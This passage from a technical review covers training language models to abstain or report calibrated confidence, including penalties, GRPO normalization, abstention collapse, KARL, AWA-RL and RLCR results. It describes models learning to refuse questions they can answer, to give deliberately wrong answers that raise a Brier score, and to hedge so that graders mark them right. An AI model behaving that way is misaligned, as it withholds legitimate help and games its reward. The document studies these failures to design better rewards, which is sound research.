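One model that follows whatever penalty the user states would be more convenient. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one by drawing the penalty at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stating it in each prompt. The model did abstain more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate differed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 for the separately trained models. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better overall. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that the changing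 penalty acted partly as noise in the reward during training. The model had mostly learned one level of caution, as the fixed-penalty models had. The models that Kalai and colleagues tested followed the stated rule more closely, especially GPT-5-mini when told to guess, but none of the four larger ones was cautious enough at high penalties.

Until one model can adjust its caution properly, an operator can combine several. Mohamadi and colleagues first asked the most cautious model and moved to a less cautious one after each abstention. On the math problems, this got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 queries per problem, compared with 91.1% for taking the most common of 16 answers from the λ = 0 model. But the last model almost never abstains, and the final error rate was about 10%. Stopping one model earlier reduced errors to 6.9% and left 4.6% of the problems unanswered.

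Asking the same model again after it abstains also works well. On the logic puzzles, the λ = 1 model got 77.5% right on the first try and abstained on 19.5%. When it was allowed up to 64 tries, stopping at its first answer, it got 92.5% right and abstained on 0.5%. About four in five of the answers it gave after first abstaining were right. Many of the first abstentions therefore came from an unlucky line of reasoning on puzzles the model could solve.

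### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of questions a model answered wrongly divided by the number it did not answer correctly, including those it abstained on. The rate is 0% for a model that always abstains and 100% for one that never does, as long as none of its answers are only partly correct.

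Leading models differ widely on this measure. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* put it at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer can lower the rate without losing accuracy, as OpenAI did between GPT-5.6 Sol, at 92%, and GPT-6 Astra, at 51% (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

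But the rate can also fall because a model abstains on questions it could answer. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong and abstains on 20. Its rate is 20/40, or 50%. If it also abstained on 20 of the questions it had got right, its rate would drop to 20/60, or 33%, although it would make just as many errors and be less useful. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%.

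The company's main score on the test avoids this problem by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Needless abstentions lower this score, which would fall from 40 to 20 in the example. But the penalty for a wrong answer is fixed at 1, so a model that knows a lot can score well while guessing freely. On the September leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and a score of 43, one point behind the leader. It must have answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, which is nearly three quarters of those it did not get right. With a penalty of 3, the same answers would score about −5, slightly below the 0 it would get by abstaining on every question.

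## How trained abstention collapses into refusing everything

In abstention collapse, a model ends up abstaining on nearly every question, including ones it can answer. If the penalty for errors is large enough, a model that never answers can outscore models that do. Training that penalizes errors can lead a model to this policy even when answering selectively would score higher.

### Sampling and the KL penalty

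The reinforcement learning described in the previous section uses policy gradients. Each update makes a sampled reply more or less likely in proportion to its advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward for that question. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also divides that difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Developers often add a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. It subtracts β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved since training began. If the model began by answering with probability π₀ and now answers with probability π, the divergence for this one choice is

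π · log(π/π₀) + (1 − π) · log((1 − π)/(1 − π₀)).

When the model stops answering altogether, π is 0 and the divergence is log(1/(1 − π₀)). If the model initially answered 88% of questions, the divergence is 2.12. With β = 0.001, a common setting, the penalty for refusing everything is only 0.002 points per question, while a right answer adds 1 point.

### Groups with no right answer

In a pilot study for KARL, Gao and colleagues sampled a group of eight replies per question. Most groups that mixed abstentions with answers contained no correct answers, so any reward that ranks abstaining above an error makes abstention the best reply in those groups.

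Suppose a group has seven wrong answers, each with a reward of −1, and one abstention with a reward of 0. The mean reward is −0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65 and each error gets −0.38. If the abstention received −0.9, barely more than an error, its advantage would still be +2.65, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between the two rewards.

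A model should learn to abstain on questions it cannot answer, but each update also changes how it treats other questions. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with the ternary reward, its accuracy dropped early at every batch size they tried. With 64 questions per update, the model was soon abstaining on every question. All eight responses in each group then received the same reward, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped.

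KARL instead bases each reward on the whole group of replies. If at least one reply is correct, correct answers earn +1, while errors and abstentions both earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn +1 and errors earn −1. The table compares the rewards on NaturalQuestions, and its last column gives the score per 100 questions at a penalty of 1.

| Model | Training reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with λ = 1 |
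|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | correctness only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ternary | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | none | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | correctness only | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% | −26.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ternary | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 |
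| Qwen2.5 7B | KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 |

The ternary reward left both models with fewer right answers than before training, and Qwen lost about half of its right answers. KARL recovered them but also added wrong answers, more in Qwen than in Llama. Compared with the ternary reward, KARL made Llama answer 13 more questions in every 100, and 60% of those extra answers were right. It made Qwen answer 33.5 more, of which only 43% were right, so with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, Qwen scores worse with KARL. Gao and colleagues compare the methods on a reliability score from earlier work, which is 51.3 for Qwen with KARL and 26.0 with the ternary reward. On that score, a model that always abstains gets 0, as does one that is always wrong.

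A very small reward for abstaining can cause a collapse. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.05, so abstaining should give a higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is below 5%. The trained model refused 99.9% of the test questions, while a model trained with no reward for abstaining got 49.3% right. Group normalization may explain this. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 replies per question and normalized the rewards within each group. When one reply abstains and the other 15 are wrong, the abstention's normalized reward is √15, or about 3.9, whether abstaining earns 0.05 or 0.5. They also used no KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point.

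### Why the KL penalty does not stop the collapse

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, explain why a KL penalty would probably not have helped. They describe the choice to answer with a number v, which gives a probability of answering

π = 1/(1 + e^(−v)).

If the chance of being right is q, answering has an expected score of m = q − (1 − q) · λ, and the expected reward is π · m. A small change in v changes π at the rate π(1 − π). The combined push of the reward and the KL penalty on v is therefore

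π(1 − π) · (m − β(v − v₀)),

where v₀ is the starting value of v. Che and colleagues call π(1 − π) the saturation factor. It multiplies both forces, so as answers become rare, the pull back toward the starting model fades along with the reward's push.

With λ = 4.5 and q = 0.3, m is −2.85. If β = 0.001 and the model initially answered 88% of the time, the KL pull is only 0.3% as strong as the reward's push when the probability of answering has dropped to 0.001. The saturation factor is also about 0.001 at that point. The two forces balance at v ≈ −2,848, where the model would in practice never answer.

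A bonus for keeping the model's choices varied has the same weakness. Reversing the KL divergence, so that it measures the distance from the starting model to the current one, gives a pull that does not fade, but in the same example it would hold the answer rate at only about 0.03%.

### Three conditions for collapse

Abstaining is correct when q is 0.3 and λ is 4.5. The model has collapsed when it also stops answering questions with a high q. This would not happen if every question had its own v, because m would be positive on the easy questions and their v would rise. Che and colleagues prove that, with a weak KL penalty, such a model would learn Chow's rule.

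In the class of models they analyze, collapse requires three conditions at once:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- The questions share a confidence signal with a limited range, and the model decides from it whether to answer.
- Abstaining is an action the model can take during training.

Suppose 80% of the training questions have a 0.25 chance of a right answer and 20% have a 0.95 chance. With λ = 4.5, answering a hard question loses 3.125 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.725. Weighted by their shares, the hard questions contribute −2.50 points and the easy ones +0.145. Lowering the model's chance of answering by the same amount on every question therefore saves about 17 times as many points on the hard questions as it loses on the easy ones.

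The model could instead learn to answer only when its confidence signal is high. Because the signal has a limited range, the model would need to give it a large weight to sharply separate questions it should answer from those it should refuse. Learning that weight takes much longer than learning to answer less often overall. By then, the model rarely answers anything, so it has little to learn from.

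The collapse is hard to spot in the reward curve because it produces nearly all the improvement that perfect training would. In this example, a model averages −2.36 points per question if it answers everything, 0 if it refuses everything, and 0.145 if it answers only the easy questions. Che and colleagues prove that, under conditions a developer can check from the training logs, the average reward rises toward zero roughly as −1/t, where t is the training time. When π is small, v changes at a rate proportional to π, and log π changes at about the same rate as v. As a result, 1/π grows at a roughly constant rate, so doubling the training time roughly halves both the answer rate and the remaining loss.

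### How normalization changes the threshold

Those results describe plain policy gradients. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, also changes the threshold the model learns. Suppose a group of eight replies contains seven abstentions, which earn 0, and one answer, which earns r. The average reward is r/8, so the answer is 7r/8 above it and each abstention is r/8 below it. The variance is

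((7r/8)² + 7 · (r/8)²)/8 = 7r²/64,

and the standard deviation is √7 · |r|/8. Dividing 7r/8 by this gives an advantage of +√7, about 2.65, if the answer is right and −√7 if it is wrong.

The size of r has canceled out. A wrong answer gets −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. If the answer is right with probability q, its expected advantage is

q · √7 − (1 − q) · √7 = √7 · (2q − 1),

which is positive when q is above 1/2. With λ = 4.5, Chow's threshold is 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82. On a question with q = 0.7, answering has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 · 4.5 = −0.65, so the model should abstain. But its expected advantage is 2.65 · 0.4 = 1.06, so training encourages it to answer.

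The cancellation affects groups with at most one answer. When answers are more common, the penalty matters again and training discourages answering. Che and colleagues find that the two effects balance when the answer rate is on the order of 1/G, where G is the number of replies in a group. For questions between the two thresholds, the group size determines how often the model abstains. On questions with q below 1/2, normalized training pushes toward abstention at every answer rate, so normalization doesn't prevent a collapse.

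The prediction was checked by training only a small answer-or-abstain component on recorded answers from a real model. When answers were rare, penalties of 4 and 9 pushed the component equally hard, within the tolerance set for the test.

Developers can avoid the cancellation by subtracting a baseline without dividing by the standard deviation. This restores the intended penalty, but the model can still collapse into refusing everything. Another common technique is to discard groups whose rewards are all equal and sample new ones. When the probability of answering is 0.001, 99.2% of groups of eight replies contain no answers, so each update requires sampling many more groups. Che and colleagues prove that replacing the equal-reward groups doesn't change the reward's expected effect per sampled reply.

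### Questions the model could still answer

Che and colleagues then trained complete language models with λ = 4.5. Their main model was Qwen2.5 1.5B, and the questions came from the factual datasets TriviaQA and PopQA. In the training mixture, 80% of the questions had estimated success rates between 0.15 and 0.35, and the other 20% had rates of at least 0.90. They restricted the first word of each reply to one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could read the model's exact probability of answering. They used a baseline but did not divide by the standard deviation, so normalization could not have caused the result.

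They tested the model on 500 easy questions that it had not trained on. The median probability of answering started at 1.000 and fell below 0.008 within ten updates in all three runs. By update 8,000, it was below 0.00002. To check whether the model still knew the answers, they forced it to answer each question 256 times at several points during training, and it was right 94% to 97% of the time.

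To test the proposed cause, Che and colleagues ran a control that removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the KL penalty and the same random choices. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 at every check, so the reward signal from the hard questions must have caused the other models to stop answering the easy ones. At the end of training, the reward gradient on a fixed set of questions was exactly zero in the collapsed models and 108 in the control run. The gradient of the KL penalty in the collapsed models was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

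One run of the larger Qwen2.5 7B started from a more cautious model, which answered only 51% of the questions it could answer when it had the option to refuse. Its median probability of answering fell to around 0.0001 within ten updates and stayed there for roughly 6,000. Between updates 6,310 and 7,943, the median recovered to 1.0, but the average was only 0.65, so the model still refused many questions most of the time. A developer with a smaller training budget would have stopped before that happened. The theory predicts a late recovery like this because the model's weight on its confidence signal keeps growing slowly.

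These runs show that the collapse can happen in a real language model, but not how common it is. Both models belong to one family, and Che and colleagues built the training mixture so that answering everything would lose points. A forced choice at the first word is also simpler than an ordinary refusal, which can take many forms and come after some reasoning. Che and colleagues' proof for whole sequences assumes that separate parameters control answers and refusals, which is not true of an ordinary language model. Gao and colleagues observed 100% abstention in a model that wrote "I don't know", so collapse does not require a forced first word. They did not test whether the saturation factor caused it.

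### When the ternary reward works

TruthRL, described in the previous section, used a ternary reward without collapsing. Che and colleagues point out that its penalty was 1, so Chow's threshold was already 1/2 and normalization would have changed nothing. Its retrieved documents may also have made answering worthwhile on average.

The published accuracies fit the second explanation. Before training, TruthRL's Llama model was right on about 53% of the questions it attempted, slightly above the threshold. In KARL, without documents, the same Llama model was right on 41% of its attempts and Qwen on 34%. The ternary reward made both abstain on more than half of the questions.

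Accuracy can also rise during training, so the outcome may depend on how quickly the model improves. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a model on problems with numerical answers, using a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong one. It found a critical penalty below which the model keeps answering. In one run, answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining once accuracy passed 0.75, and the model reached that accuracy within 40 updates. At four times the critical penalty, the threshold was 0.90. Accuracy on the problems the model answered reached only 0.80 in one run and 0.77 in another, and the model came to abstain even on problems it had always solved before training.

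Below the critical penalty, the model answered too often, including on most of the problems where its earlier success rate was under Chow's threshold. Raising the penalty above that point made it abstain too often, but did not make it base its decisions on its chance of solving each problem.

### Two stages of training in KARL

One way to avoid collapse while keeping abstention as an action is to first teach the model to answer. In KARL's first stage, half of the questions use the correctness-only reward and half use KARL's own. Under the correctness-only reward, all responses in a group containing only errors and abstentions get the same reward, so the group has no effect on training. This keeps abstention from becoming the dominant response before the model has learned to recall more answers. In the second stage, every question uses KARL's reward.

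Gao and colleagues tested the mix on Llama. When they used only KARL's reward from the start, the model got 36.0% right and abstained on 50.0%. When they rewarded only correctness in the first stage, it stopped abstaining and never started again, because it no longer sampled any abstentions that the second stage could reward. The method also needs hard training questions. When Llama was trained on questions it already answered correctly about 90% of the time, it abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong.

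KARL's reward does not match Chow's rule, because it contains no adjustable penalty for an error. Suppose the other seven replies in a group of eight are all answers, each with a chance q of being right. An abstention earns +1 only if all seven are wrong, which has probability (1 − q)⁷. An answer earns +1 with probability q. The two options have equal expected rewards when

(1 − q)⁷ = q,

or at q ≈ 0.20. With groups of four the crossover is about 0.32, and with groups of 16 it is about 0.13. A developer who samples more replies to measure the model's knowledge better therefore also lowers the threshold for answering.

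Lucky guesses can also make a model appear to know the answer. If the model has a 0.25 chance of being right and answers every time, 90% of groups of eight responses will contain at least one right answer. In those groups, KARL scores an abstention −1, the same as an error, even though Chow's rule would have the model abstain whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is above 1/3.

KARL's threshold also rises from about 0.2 toward 0.5 as the model abstains more, regardless of how much an error harms the user. In a group with one answer and seven abstentions, each abstention gets a reward of −1 if the answer is right and +1 if it is wrong. After normalization, the answer gets +√7 if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong, so the threshold is again 1/2.

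If the model abstains on everything, no sampled answer is ever right, and every reply earns the maximum reward of +1. But GRPO does not simply maximize average reward here. A separate analysis, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), proves that when rewards depend on the rest of the group, training without dividing by the standard deviation gives a reply extra credit for lowering the other replies' rewards. In KARL, right answers get this credit because they make abstentions in the same group lose points. This works against collapse, but it doesn't make the threshold match how bad an error is.

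### Adjusting the reward for abstaining

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep the ternary reward but adjust the advantage of each abstention. They estimate the model's chance of being right as p̂, the share of right answers among the replies that attempt the question, and add 1 − 2p̂ to each abstention's normalized advantage. This adjustment ranges from +1 when all the attempts are wrong to −1 when all are right.

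Adding the same amount to the reward for abstaining before normalization would weaken the signal from rare right answers. Suppose a group has one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. Under the ternary reward, the right answer has an advantage of 2.12. If each abstention earned 1 − 2/6 = 0.67 instead of 0, that advantage would drop to 1.54. Pan and colleagues found that this version lowered average accuracy by 0.76 percentage points compared with the ternary reward.

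The adjustment is zero at p̂ = 1/2, so it keeps the ternary reward's threshold and strengthens the incentive on either side of it. It increases the push toward abstaining in a group of wrong answers and abstentions, and does nothing in a group of only abstentions, so it does not directly remedy collapse. On Llama 3.1 8B, it beat the ternary reward on 17 of 31 test sets, measured by how well abstentions match unanswerable questions. Each result comes from a single run, and 17 of 31 is close to what chance would give.

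Zhang and colleagues' method, AWA-RL, addresses collapse more directly by changing the abstention reward during training. They measure the model's success rate p on each question, then set the base reward for abstaining to 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Abstaining therefore has a higher expected reward than answering when p is below 0.5 if γ = 1, but only when p is below about 0.25 if γ = 0.2.

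If the model abstains more often than these success rates imply, the method lowers the reward for abstaining, down to −1 when the whole batch abstains. A wrong answer then gets a higher reward than an abstention, which pushes the model back toward answering but also temporarily rewards guessing. The correction has to happen while some groups still contain answers, because when every response in a group gets −1, normalization leaves no training signal.

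AWA-RL prevented the near-total refusal that the fixed reward of 0.05 caused. With γ = 0.2, the model got 45.9% right, got 29.5% wrong, and abstained on 24.6%. Without a reward for abstaining, it got 49.3% right and 49.0% wrong.

AWA-RL has a smaller advantage over fixed abstention rewards when the model has already been trained to search. When Zhang and colleagues started from a model fine-tuned on 5,000 successful searches, fixed rewards no longer caused a collapse. A fixed reward of 0.4 gave 46.9% right and 19.3% wrong, while AWA-RL with γ = 0.5 gave 48.4% right and 21.0% wrong. About half of the extra answers were wrong, so AWA-RL mainly changed the balance between answering and abstaining.

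KARL, TIAR and AWA-RL all build the threshold into the trained model, so a user for whom errors are more or less harmful cannot change the threshold without retraining. Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training, having the model report its confidence with every answer, and applying the threshold afterwards.

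## Training a confidence report and setting the threshold afterwards

Under this design, the model gives each answer a confidence report, its stated probability of being right, and the software that runs the model withholds the answer if the report is below the user's threshold. If the report is 0.8, a user who loses 3 points for an error has a threshold of 0.75 and sees the answer, while a user who loses 9 points has a threshold of 0.9 and sees "I don't know". One trained model can serve both users if its reports are accurate, so training has to give accurate reports the highest expected reward.

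### Why the Brier score rewards an honest report

A scoring rule gives a score to a stated probability after the outcome is clear. It is strictly proper if stating the true probability has a higher expected score than stating anything else. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) traces the theory back to McCarthy in 1956 and Savage in 1971. The most familiar example, the Brier score, comes from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. Written so that higher is better, it is

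1 − (Y − c)²,

where c is the report and Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the chance of being right is q, the expected score is

q · (1 − (1 − c)²) + (1 − q) · (1 − c²) = 1 − q(1 − q) − (c − q)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when c = q and negative otherwise. With q = 0.3, the expected score is 0.79 for a report of 0.3 and 0.43 for a report of 0.9.

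The square is essential. If the score were 1 minus the plain distance between Y and c, the expected score at q = 0.3 would be 0.7 − 0.4c, so the best report would be 0. A model trained this way would learn to report 0 whenever q was below one half and 1 whenever q was above it.

Che and colleagues point out that the gradient of the Brier score with respect to the report is 2(q − c), which stays large even when the report is 0, so this design avoids collapsing into refusing everything. However, if the model writes its report as text and almost always writes 0, training rarely samples any other number and the gradient fades. They consider this harmless in practice because language models start out overconfident. They also simulated a Brier score that was constant for all reports below the threshold. The learned reports then drifted onto the threshold, and the resulting abstentions were no better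 and often worse.

### Why a proper score is not enough

The Brier score rewards an honest report but not a good answer. A model with a 0.3 chance of being right has an expected score of 0.79 if it gives its best answer and reports 0.3. If it gives a deliberately wrong answer and reports 0, it scores 1. The expected score for an honest report is 1 − q(1 − q), where q is the chance that the answer is right. This is lowest at q = 1/2, so whenever the model's chance of being right is below one half, it can raise its score by answering worse.

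Adding a bonus α for a right answer fixes this. The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so the best report is still q, and the expected score becomes αq + 1 − q(1 − q). With α = 2, the honest attempt has an expected score of 2 · 0.3 + 0.79 = 1.39, while the deliberate error still scores 1. The table gives the expected score of an honest report under four bonuses.

| Chance of being right | No bonus | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
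|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.05 | 0.953 | 0.978 | 1.003 | 1.053 |
| 0.30 | 0.790 | 0.940 | 1.090 | 1.390 |
| 0.60 | 0.760 | 1.060 | 1.360 | 1.960 |
| 0.90 | 0.910 | 1.360 | 1.810 | 2.710 |

A bonus of 0.5 is too small, because a deliberate error still has a higher expected score than an answer with a 0.3 chance of being right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) use a bonus of 1 in a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They prove that, for any answer, an honest confidence report has the highest expected reward, and that among answers reported honestly, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward. In the table's terms, the expected score is 1 + q², which increases steadily from q = 0.

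Che and colleagues nevertheless recommend a bonus above 1. With a bonus of exactly 1, a right answer reported at 0 earns 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, the same as a wrong answer reported at 0. A model that always reports 0 therefore gains nothing from a right answer until it also raises its reports. The theorem still holds, because it identifies the best combination of answer and report, while Che and colleagues describe a point where training could stall. The table shows that the incentive is weak near that point, since raising the chance of being right from 0 to 0.05 gains 0.003 with a bonus of 1 and 0.053 with a bonus of 2.

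The bonus needed depends on the scoring rule. Damani and colleagues show that it must be at least as large as the greatest amount by which the penalty for a right answer can exceed the penalty for a wrong answer at the same reported confidence c. For the Brier score, this difference is 1 − 2c, which is never above 1. For the logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, it is log((1 − c)/c), which grows without limit as c approaches 0, so no bonus is large enough.

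### Deliberate errors in real training

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested whether language models actually learn to answer wrongly on purpose. They trained Qwen2.5 3B with several rewards on HotpotQA-Modified, a set of questions with accompanying documents, some of which the researchers had removed. The table gives the share of right answers by difficulty. (Tan and colleagues doubled the Brier penalty instead of halving the bonus, which creates the same incentive as α = 0.5.)

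| Training reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier score, no bonus | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier score, α = 0.5 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score, α = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

With no bonus, the model stopped giving any right answers. With a bonus of 0.5, it lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. Some of its replies were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, so a badly chosen reward can bring back needless abstention even when the model has no separate option to abstain.

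The 0.5 bonus reduced accuracy to almost zero at every difficulty on one set of math problems but did hardly any harm on another. Results with the bonus of 1 stayed close to those of correctness-only training on all four datasets, so the weak point that Che and colleagues identified did not cause a visible problem.

### One reward for all thresholds

The bonus of 1 also follows from Chow's rule. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues first stated a random threshold t in each training question and penalized errors to match. The model barely responded to the stated threshold and refused too often even at t = 0, much like the model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with varying penalties.

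Wu and colleagues then had the model report a confidence c and calculated its average score over all thresholds. For a user with threshold t, let a right answer earn 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, so that answering pays exactly when the chance of being right is above t. The software answers if t is at most c and abstains otherwise. If every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a right answer earns on average

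c + (the integral of 2t − 1 from c to 1) = c + (c − c²) = 2c − c²,

and a wrong one earns −c + (c − c²) = −c². These are exactly the RLCR rewards, 1 − (1 − c)² and −c². Training with RLCR therefore prepares a model for users with every attitude to risk, in equal proportions.

A developer who expects mostly cautious users can give high thresholds more weight. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting their conditions for honest reports and best-effort answers is a weighted average of this kind plus a fixed amount for a right answer or a fixed amount for a wrong one. The amount for a right answer must be at least as large as the amount for a wrong one. A bonus of 2 adds one more point for a right answer.

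### What the trained reports achieve

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B once on HotpotQA-Modified and once on math problems. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Trained on | Tested on | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
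|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | six other datasets | correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | six other datasets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Math | math | correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Math | math | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Math | five other datasets | correctness only | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
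| Math | five other datasets | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

After training on correctness alone, the model's stated confidence was useless for choosing which answers to withhold. RLCR made the confidence reports far more accurate with almost no loss of correct answers. But on unfamiliar datasets its calibration error was still 0.21 or more, which is enough to put many answers on the wrong side of a threshold. The RLCR-trained model also gave high confidence to contradictory answers when asked the same question several times.

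RLCR models write an analysis of their uncertainty before giving a confidence score, but the reward matters more for calibration than the analysis does. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's calibration error was only 0.09 even without the analysis. Adding an analysis to the correctness-only model lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. A separate classifier trained to spot the correctness-only model's mistakes ranked answers to math problems better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.78, but it requires running a second large model.

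Wu and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3 4B on math and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. They also tried taking the confidence from the critic, a network that some reinforcement learning methods train alongside the model to predict its reward. The last column is calculated from the share of answers each model rightly gave or withheld, using a threshold of 0.5 and a penalty of 1.

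| Model | Accuracy if it answers everything | AUROC | Calibration error | Score per 100 with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, correctness only | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 | −25.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, stated confidence | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, critic | 38.7% | 0.88 | 0.06 | 18.4 |
| o4-mini | 52.7% | 0.74 | 0.16 | 22.5 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 39.8 |

Wu and colleagues emphasize that the small model separates its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5 does. GPT-5 still scores higher because it can solve many more of the problems.

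Wu and colleagues also describe calibration as a skill that transfers to other subjects, citing results on SimpleQA's factual questions. Training on math raised the model's AUROC on these questions from 0.56 to 0.70, so part of the skill transferred. But the model could answer only 5.8% of the questions correctly, and with a threshold of 0.5 it still gave at least 40 wrong answers per 100 questions. Its score was about −40, compared with −80 before training and 0 for a model that always abstains.

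Che and colleagues tested a bonus of 2 on the same mixture of easy and hard questions that had made their abstaining models collapse. In three runs of Qwen2.5 1.5B, coverage of the easy questions rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The model was right on more than 90% of those easy questions, so it still needlessly withheld answers to about a fifth of them. One run of the 7B model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy.

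Che and colleagues measured the models' confidence with a linear probe, a simple formula trained to extract a number from a model's internal activity after it processes the question, rather than having the models state their confidence in words. Their results therefore support the reward and setting the threshold afterwards, but do not show whether a written report would work as well.

### Does stated confidence track correctness?

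A model's written confidence report may mainly express how ready the model is to stand by its answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested eight models. Each model first answered a question and stated its confidence, without being told that it could later abstain. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know".

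Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and confidence format, stated confidence had an AUROC that was on average 0.16 higher for predicting the later choice than for predicting whether the answer was right. When confidence was instead computed from the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, the average difference was indistinguishable from zero.

That gap alone proves little, because if a model abstains whenever its confidence is below some level, its confidence will predict its abstentions better than its errors, even if that confidence is an honest but noisy estimate of its chance of being right. Kumaran therefore took the four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning and removed the part of their stated confidence that the answer probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better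 than chance (0.49). This test assumes that the answer probabilities capture most of the model's information about its chance of being right.

Evidence from Google's Gemma 4 31B also supports this. A probe of the model's internal activity just after it had answered predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. These reports are fairly sincere, since they match what the model goes on to do, but they are poorly calibrated to its chance of being right.

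The best reply is that training can change what the reports track. Kumaran studied existing models and suggests that their training may have rewarded a cautious or confident style without tying it to correctness. RLCR and the method of Wu and colleagues directly tie confidence to correctness, and both made written reports better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Neither group ran Kumaran's two-step test on its trained models, so the reports may still contain a component that reflects only commitment. Kumaran also acknowledges that stated confidence carries some information about correctness even without such training.

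Operators could use answer probabilities instead, but these also have limits. In Damani and colleagues' tests, the correctness-only model's answer probabilities ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's reports did on HotpotQA (AUROC 0.72 against 0.69), but worse on the six other datasets (0.60 against 0.68). A model that reasons at length before answering has usually settled on its answer before writing it down, so the final probabilities are high whether or not the reasoning was sound. In the reasoning models Kumaran tested, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than answer probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

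### Graders that credit hedged answers

A proper score trains the model to predict the grader's verdict, which may differ from the truth. Che and colleagues warn that language-model graders sometimes give credit for vague or hedged text. Suppose a model has a 0.3 chance of being right, and hedging gets a fifth of its wrong answers marked as right. Its chance of a favorable verdict is then 0.3 + 0.7 · 0.2 = 0.44, which is also its best report. At a threshold of 0.4, the software would show an answer that it should withhold.

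The bonus for right answers makes this worse because it rewards hedging. With a bonus of 2, hedging raises the expected score from 1.39 to 1.63. Che and colleagues limit their claims to answers that a program can check. Damani and colleagues trained only on such answers (exact matches for HotpotQA and numerical answers for math), so their results don't show how the method would work on essays or medical advice.

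### Choosing the threshold from labelled cases

An operator can use questions with known answers to adjust the cut-off for overstated confidence. If answers with reported confidence near 0.9 are right 75% of the time, a user with a penalty of 3 should set the cut-off at 0.9.

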